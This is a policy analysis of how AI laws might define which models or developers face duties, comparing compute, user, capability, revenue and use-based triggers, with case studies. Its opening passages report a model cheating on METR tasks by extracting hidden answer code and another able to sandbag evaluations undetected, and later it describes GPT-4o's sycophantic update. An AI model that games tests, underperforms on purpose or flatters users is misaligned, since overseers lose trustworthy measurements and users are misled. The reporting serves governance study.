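In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. METR could not settle on a figure because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

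METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR counted the cheated tasks as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

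If a law had set its threshold at 30 hours, Sol would have been under it by METR's usual method and over it by either of the alternatives, and a company's lawyers could have defended any of the three methods. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

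Tests also go out of date. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated about fourteen months after its launch, meaning it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Epoch had also addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. A statute that named the benchmark and a pass mark in 2025 would already have needed amending twice.

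Hobbhahn and colleagues expected some of the benchmarks they chose to become saturated as well. They would retire a benchmark once the three best models came within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they suspected that HumanEval had reached that point by May 2025. They want the benchmarks to be public so that providers can test themselves, but public questions can leak into training data. They therefore propose that the authority keep some hidden questions of its own, much as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench.

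The hardest problem to fix is that a model may behave differently when somebody is testing it. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has found this only when Astra was instructed to do it, and its other tests suggest that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol does. Still, a developer who wanted a low score could in principle tell the model to produce one, and an inspector reading the model's reasoning might see nothing odd.

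Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter developers from reporting artificially low scores, because poor scores make a product look bad to customers. They would also ban training on the test questions, and if the authority got a much better result with the same method, its figure would replace the developer's. The reputational argument works for the general benchmarks in their proposal, which companies advertise. It is much weaker for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where a low score may be good publicity.

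A law would also have to specify which version of the model to test. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from the version with special access for security work, not the default product. METR received a version of Sol without the usual safeguards. A version without safeguards is the right one for a legal trigger, because safeguards sometimes fail. Astra refuses 91.5% of OpenAI's own attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol, but that still leaves about one attempt in twelve that it doesn't refuse.

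Test results can still serve as legal evidence, but these problems affect who should bear the burden of proof. A low score can come from a broken set-up, a small token budget or deliberate underperformance, so it is poor proof that a model lacks an ability. A high score is better evidence, provided that someone has checked for cheating. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it was sure. A law could likewise impose duties once a result falls in the uncertain range and lift them if the developer shows that the model lacks the ability. Raman and colleagues recommend such safety margins for thresholds generally. If the threshold were 30 hours and the rule used the top of the confidence interval, Sol would have been covered even under METR's standard method, where the top is 40 hours. The drawback is that some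 harmless models would carry duties until their developers showed that they lacked the ability.

### Testing everything to find out what to test

If duties depend on test results, somebody must test every model to learn which ones have duties. The cost depends mostly on the number of models. As a rough ceiling, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a single benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. Six benchmarks at the ceiling come to $6,000 and 18 working days for each model. The table applies those figures to several groups of models, including the more than 80,000 modified Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 and the 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The group of 500 is hypothetical, and its staged figure assumes that models drop out at the same rate as the 33 in the trial.

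| Who is tested, and how | Benchmark runs | Maximum running cost | Maximum staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 modified models, all six tests | 480,000 | $480 million | 1.4 million days |
| 80,000 modified models, first test only | 80,000 | $80 million | 240,000 days |
| 500 models, all six tests | 3,000 | $3 million | 9,000 days |
| 500 models, in stages | about 1,420 | $1.4 million | about 4,300 days |
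| 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, all six tests | 180 | $180,000 | 540 days |

Testing every model is impractical, but a first filter such as training compute reduces the work to what a modest team could do. Testing in stages reduces it further. In the trial data, 14 of the 33 models pass the first stage and 11 pass the second, if a model must pass both of the second stage's tests to continue. Actual costs should be lower than those in the table, because most developers already run MMLU-Pro and can reuse their set-up for later models.

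General benchmarks, however, are cheaper than the tests that matter most for safety, which check whether a model can do something specific and dangerous and often need specialists. AISI's longest hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so one attempt at each of 78 tasks would cost around $780. Paying people to design private tasks, look for cheating and study a model's attacks on a real browser costs more than the computing, but OpenAI's account of its work on Astra doesn't include a figure for that work. Another Joint Research Centre study, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends saving costly safety evaluations for models that pass a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

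The part about high-risk fields is important because a filter based only on general size or ability would miss models like ESM3, undoing much of the argument for capability tests. ESM3 used a tenth of the compute in the European threshold and would fail every general exam. A filter that also considers a model's field could send a protein-design model straight to a biology test, whatever its size. That approach still depends on developers being honest about what a model is for, or on the Commission using its power to evaluate models itself. It would also miss a general model that is weak overall but has been privately fine-tuned to be good at one dangerous task.

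## The case for company size, and the case for regulating uses instead

FLOP counts, user counts and test scores all describe a particular model, but some critics would base legal duties on the company or the use instead. One group would regulate the companies that build advanced AI, whichever models they are working on. Another would regulate the settings in which people use AI, because even a very simple program can ruin lives if a government relies on it.

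### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest argument for starting with the company, using a comparison between drugs and banking. US regulators approve drugs product by product, and a pill rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks themselves because the safety of a bank's products depends on how its managers run it every day, and one failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a leading AI developer is more like a bank.

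Some of the dangers they describe don't come from any particular model. A foreign state might steal a valuable training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Other dangers come from using models together. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make pathogens and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be riskier than either alone. It might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any compute threshold.

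A company trigger also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies found in its systems, and on the tests it used. Between these reports, it would also report big decisions, whether they concerned what it called a new model or an update.

They also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger. If finding such an ability brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. A law could weaken that incentive by making every developer above a compute threshold run the tests.

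Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI, or plans to in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration. In July 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they expect that group to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would have to update the trigger less often.

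A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in such a small industry. If dangerous abilities spread to many companies well behind the leaders, Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leaders would still need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies. That is a large concession, because better algorithms and distillation keep reducing the cost of matching last year's best models.

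### Revenue as a measure of size

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) proposes measuring a company by its revenue. Appenzeller and Perault wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so has a financial interest in rules that exempt them.

Their best point is that a model's cost is hard to establish. Their example is a DeepSeek model built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but that all of the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. A threshold of $100 million in training costs would exempt the model if only the final run counted, but cover it if the research counted too. Revenue is easier to establish, and a company with plenty of it can afford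 lawyers and auditors.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues instead that the cost of large training runs already keeps small developers below a compute threshold. Appenzeller and Perault answer that start-ups raise large sums because they need the money to compete. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a company that can spend $100 million on training still counts as small.

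The level of the threshold matters as much as the choice of revenue as the measure. Appenzeller and Perault think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal is too low, and prefer something like the $550 billion cut-off in a congressional competition bill or the $100 billion of revenue in a Texas proposal. The Texas figure would exempt a laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue, which goes well beyond protecting start-ups.

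Revenue, which they also present as a measure of how people use AI, is a poor one. A company's revenue includes everything it sells, so a supermarket chain with a little-used chatbot has very high revenue, while a free app with fifty million users may bring in almost nothing. Revenue shows commercial scale and ability to pay, but not how many people use any particular model.

### What the state laws require

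California, New York and Illinois combine a condition about the model with one about the company. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier model is a foundation model (the American counterpart of a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB 53*).

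New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses almost the same definitions. An earlier version also required compute costs of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* adds that it covered distilled models too, and that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. She says Illinois's SB 315 matches California's wording.

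The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate by control. The revenue of a company that owns and controls a laboratory therefore counts toward the laboratory's $500 million threshold, but the revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't.

The table shows which of New York's main duties apply under the compute condition alone and which require both conditions. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evading control.

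| Duty under the RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP only | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
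| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |

California divides the central duties in the same way. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but only large ones need a framework. Revenue alone triggers no duties in either state.

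Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this sort of combination, where a developer's models determine whether it has duties but the duties cover the whole organisation, as a possible step toward a full company trigger. New York, for example, requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.

California's legislators knew that the revenue condition might leave out dangerous developers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes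 to the legislature each year.

### Three invented companies

Suppose a rich laboratory sells a popular assistant, a newcomer has raised a lot of money but has few customers, and a large insurer has trained its own small model to assess claims. The last two rows compare the state laws with Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition and with a trigger based on revenue alone.

| | Rich laboratory | Newcomer | Insurer |
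|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Revenue last year | $6 billion | $40 million | $30 billion |
| Spending on general AI development last year | $8 billion | $1.2 billion | $50 million |
| Status in California and New York | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion in AI development spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
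| More than $500 million in revenue, with no other condition | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The newcomer's model took twice the threshold compute to train and may be as capable as the laboratory's. Yet the company does not have to publish a safety framework, and New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers. It would still not be a large developer if it gave the model away to sixty million people. Even if its sales jumped to $700 million this year, it would not become one until next January, because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year.

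The insurer has sixty times the revenue threshold in California's and New York's frontier laws, but it has no duties under them because it isn't a frontier developer. A trigger based on revenue alone would cover the insurer and require it to plan for bioweapons and runaway models, even though it uses AI to sort insurance claims. Neither approach helps a customer whose claim the model wrongly rejects.

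### Harm from simple systems

People who want to regulate uses focus on the customer that deploys an AI system. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) argues that risk depends on where an organisation deploys a system, what data it uses and whom its decisions affect. Van der Geest works for ARTICLE 19, a human-rights organisation.

Van der Geest's main example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a fairly simple algorithm that analysed personal attributes including dual nationality and income level. The algorithm systematically discriminated against minorities and low-income families. She describes unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides among the people it wrongly flagged.

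No model-based trigger would have covered this system, because it needed little computing power and the families it harmed were not its users. A trigger based on company size would not have covered it either, since a tax agency has no sales. New York's law defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, which excludes government bodies.

The AI Act addresses such cases through its list of high-risk uses, which is separate from its rules for general-purpose models. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, asylum and public benefits, and the duties for these uses don't depend on how much compute went into the system. A program that helps officials decide who should receive or repay benefits would probably be covered. Maldonado points to similar American laws, such as Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions. She would keep them separate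 from frontier laws, which deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

Use-based rules may also be easier to apply. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that regulating applications domestically is broadly feasible and already under way, but that rules on frontier development are much harder to enforce because verification is difficult.

The Dutch case is strong evidence that compute thresholds miss some serious harms, a point their defenders already accept. Van der Geest herself would keep FLOP as one input alongside capability tests and assessments of real-world effects.

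### Uses that nobody has foreseen

Legislators can decide in advance how strictly to regulate a benefits algorithm because it has one purpose. A general-purpose model may have dangerous uses that neither its developer nor the government knows about at release. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators, most of whom are generalists with little time for AI, could list those uses.

They add that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. It might develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and a customer would usually be unable to detect or correct this. The model might even try to defraud or blackmail the customer. Rules for users would do little about such dangers.

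Use-based laws can also be very broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even advertising a job on social media might have been covered, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill appears to exempt, but the same reasoning would apply to a larger employer.

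The history of the AI Act supports their point, since its original use-based scheme needed separate rules for general-purpose models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company rules would replace use-based ones. Their proposal excludes single-task systems, including those that process insurance claims, so their argument gives no reason to drop rules for the insurer or the Dutch tax agency.

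### Federal law after the November 2026 elections

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The US rules that combine compute and revenue as triggers are therefore state laws.

The most detailed federal proposal on triggers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but measures company size mainly by spending. An earlier federal draft, described in a June ArcaMax story, used the states' figure of $500 million in revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* has three tiers, and the upper two count affiliates and look back over 36 months.

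| Tier | Extra conditions beyond 10^26 FLOP | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

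The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the duties. The hypothetical newcomer would count as a large developer if it had earned at least $11 million more in the two years before last. A company that spent $3 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, however capable its model. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

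In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Unless the FRONTIER Act passed before then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the official summary lists the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let state laws survive if they were more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

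Another federal bill relies on capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

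President Trump can veto any of these bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 elections. It also says that Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws, and that California, New York and Illinois will probably help set the standard companies have to meet.

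## Which risks each trigger would have caught

Several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of whether each trigger, had it been in force, would have covered the model or its developer before the harm began. The test is hypothetical because most of the cases happened before the relevant laws applied.

The table assumes thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for training, five million users a month, a trillion tokens a month, and $500 million in annual revenue with no other condition. One capability test measures general ability, of the kind Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and the other measures hacking skill.

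| Case | Training compute | Users | Inference volume | Capability tests | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Before | Before | Probably before | Before | Before |
| Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users, October 2025 | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | No | Probably before |
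| Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners | Probably before | No | Unclear | Before | Before |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably before | Only if the models were already on sale | Only if the models were already on sale | Unclear | Before |

The table shows only which companies would have had duties. In several cases, the duties that current laws attach to these triggers would have done little about the harm.

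### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

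The fault came from a kind of fine-tuning in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

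The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-4o well before the update. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It inferred the figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but a figure 2.2 times lower would still be 1.7 × 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed the model. A trigger based on fine-tuning compute would probably have missed that change too, since the update was one of five that OpenAI had made to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year.

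But the duties would not have suited the problem, since flattery is not among the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies.

Capability tests would have missed the fault because they measure skills, and flattery is a tendency. Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It has since added one, and it now says that behaviour problems can block a launch.

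A user count would have covered ChatGPT long before April 2025. It would also have justified duties suited to the case, such as releasing an update to a small group first, watching how people respond and being ready to withdraw it. However, Röttger and colleagues want monthly counts for each exact version of a model. OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April and withdrew it before the end of the month, so it would have appeared in a monthly count only after it was gone. Counting users of the service, or of all GPT-4o versions together, would avoid this.

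Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed. OpenAI describes the behaviour and explains why it was risky. It withdrew the update within days, though no law required it to. The case is good evidence that a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, but weaker evidence of how it affects them.

### Rare problems in a very large population

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compared these estimates with the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, and The Decoder, a technology news site, multiplied the two. The last column of the table applies the same rates to an assistant with five million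 weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 3,500 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 7,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 7,500 |

One person can show several signs, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI warns that its system flags some people by mistake. If it wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people a week, most of the 560,000 in the first row.

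The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Some people in any large population are thinking about suicide, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. The developer controls how the chatbot answers them. The number of people who get a bad answer is roughly the number of users, times the share in crisis, times the chance of a bad answer. If one in a hundred people with signs of suicidal planning got a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week on ChatGPT and 75 on the smaller assistant.

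OpenAI's tests suggest that the chance of a bad answer can change a great deal between versions of a model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated scoring rated the previous GPT-5 model as following the desired behaviour 27% of the time, and the updated one 92%. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these percentages don't give the rate of bad answers among the 1.2 million people in the table. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad answer is also uncertain.

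These figures are the best empirical argument for counting users, because a small error rate affects many people only when a service is very popular. But the argument assumes that users of different services are alike. A companion app with one million users, 5% of them heavily attached to it, would have 50,000 such users. That is nearly seven times as many as the ordinary assistant with five million users, yet a threshold of five million users would miss the app.

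By October 2025, every trigger in the table would have covered ChatGPT, and OpenAI was already measuring the problem voluntarily. But OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models only that month, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. A duty triggered by user numbers could have required those tests earlier.

### The images made with Grok

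Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. At the end of December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

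Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

- The *Times* ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from a total of 4.6 million images over a slightly longer period (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which implies about three million in all.

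The CCDH figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies roughly 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any classification errors.

OECD's incident record, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million images as non-consensual. That goes further than the CCDH's definition, which depends on what an image depicts, not on whether the person agreed to it. Even the lower estimate is very large next to the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023.

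The image model was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, perhaps far less, so a training-compute trigger at that level would have missed it. Epoch AI examined leading image generators up to mid-2025 and found none that it thought had crossed 10^25 FLOP. Stable Diffusion 3, which Epoch used for comparison, took less than 10^23, so a model of that size would not meet the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model. The AI news site Data Phoenix reported that xAI gave no specifics about how it trained Aurora, an image generator that it added to Grok. It is also unclear whether Aurora made the January images.

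But xAI was probably already subject to a compute-based law, California's SB 53, which had just taken effect. Epoch estimates that xAI's language model Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the law's threshold. SB 53 didn't help the women in the pictures because its main duties concern catastrophic risk.

A user count would have left out the women and children in Grok's images and the people who saw the images on X. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, which here means those who asked for the images. If each of them asked for ten, the 4.4 million images came from only 440,000 people. Grok as a whole may well have had more than five million users, but then the trigger would have fired because of people using it for other things.

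Total inference volume would not have stood out either. Grok made about 490,000 images a day. Even if each one took as much computing as 100,000 tokens of text, a day's images would equal less than 1% of the tokens OpenAI's API processed daily in October 2025. The sudden fourteenfold rise was much more informative than the total, and a rule requiring companies to investigate such jumps might have helped after the first day or two.

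X limited image requests to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again on 14 January, but Grok's own app and website kept producing sexual images in private. A simple pre-release test, asking the tool to undress a photograph of a real person, would have found the problem. None of the triggers would have required that test, but a law against this use of AI could apply to an image model of any size.

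### Experiments on changing people's minds

The GPT-4o and Grok cases involved faults that anyone could see. Röttger and colleagues are more concerned about a slant that nobody notices, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

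In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Some debaters later returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

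| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

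In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their proposals. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new donation decision.

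This is strong evidence that a chatbot can move opinions in a short conversation when someone tells it to. It is much weaker evidence about effects on a whole society. The participants were paid to hold a focused conversation with a stranger, which most people don't do every day. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas Röttger and colleagues worry about an assistant with an unintended lean, whose effect per conversation is presumably smaller. And people who talk politics with a chatbot may be doing so instead of reading an equally slanted newspaper.

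The effect on a country's average opinion depends on how many people have such conversations. As a rough calculation, if one adult in ten has one conversation about a policy, always with an assistant pushing the same way, and 1.9 points of the effect last, average opinion across all adults moves by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale. If every adult has the conversation, it moves by 1.9 points. Repeated conversations may or may not add up to a larger effect, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

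They also point out that, for digital content in general, the number of people exposed varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. This gives a lawmaker worried about mass influence a reason to prefer a user count to a persuasion test.

The experiments don't show whether a compute threshold would cover the persuasive models. All six, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, came from large companies, and none was known to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Since the advantage came largely from writing many claims quickly, a much smaller model might do nearly as well, but the experiments didn't include one. A persuasion test would find the ability before release, but OpenAI has removed persuasion from its list of capability triggers, so the result would not trigger action under its framework.

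### Capable models below the line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models that Epoch estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not confidently place above or below that threshold. Several models that people use heavily or rate highly fall below the threshold or close to it. The table's figures for DeepSeek's models after V2 are calculated from published details.

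| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Epoch's figure |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.8 × 10^24 | A tenth of Llama 3.1-405B |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4.8 × 10^24 | V3 plus later training |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Epoch's figure |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch's figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 9.4 × 10^24, before fine-tuning | Parameters and tokens |
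| OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini | Likely below 10^25 | Small size |

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest failure of the compute trigger. Epoch AI's review of 2025 notes that R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch thinks probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute of Llama 3. If later training made up a fifth of R1's total, that total was about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about half the European threshold. A capability test should have caught R1, though the faulty run in the Joint Research Centre trial did not.

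DeepSeek's newer model is so close to the line that the answer depends on what the law counts. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 under a permissive open-source licence. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called it almost on the frontier (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*). The company's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives the larger version, V4-Pro, 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

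6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

With 34 trillion tokens, the total would have reached 10^25. The calculation also leaves out fine-tuning, which the AI Act counts. If fine-tuning took a fifth of the total, as it may have for R1, V4-Pro would cross the threshold at about 1.2 × 10^25. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and comes to only 2.5 × 10^24 by the same method.

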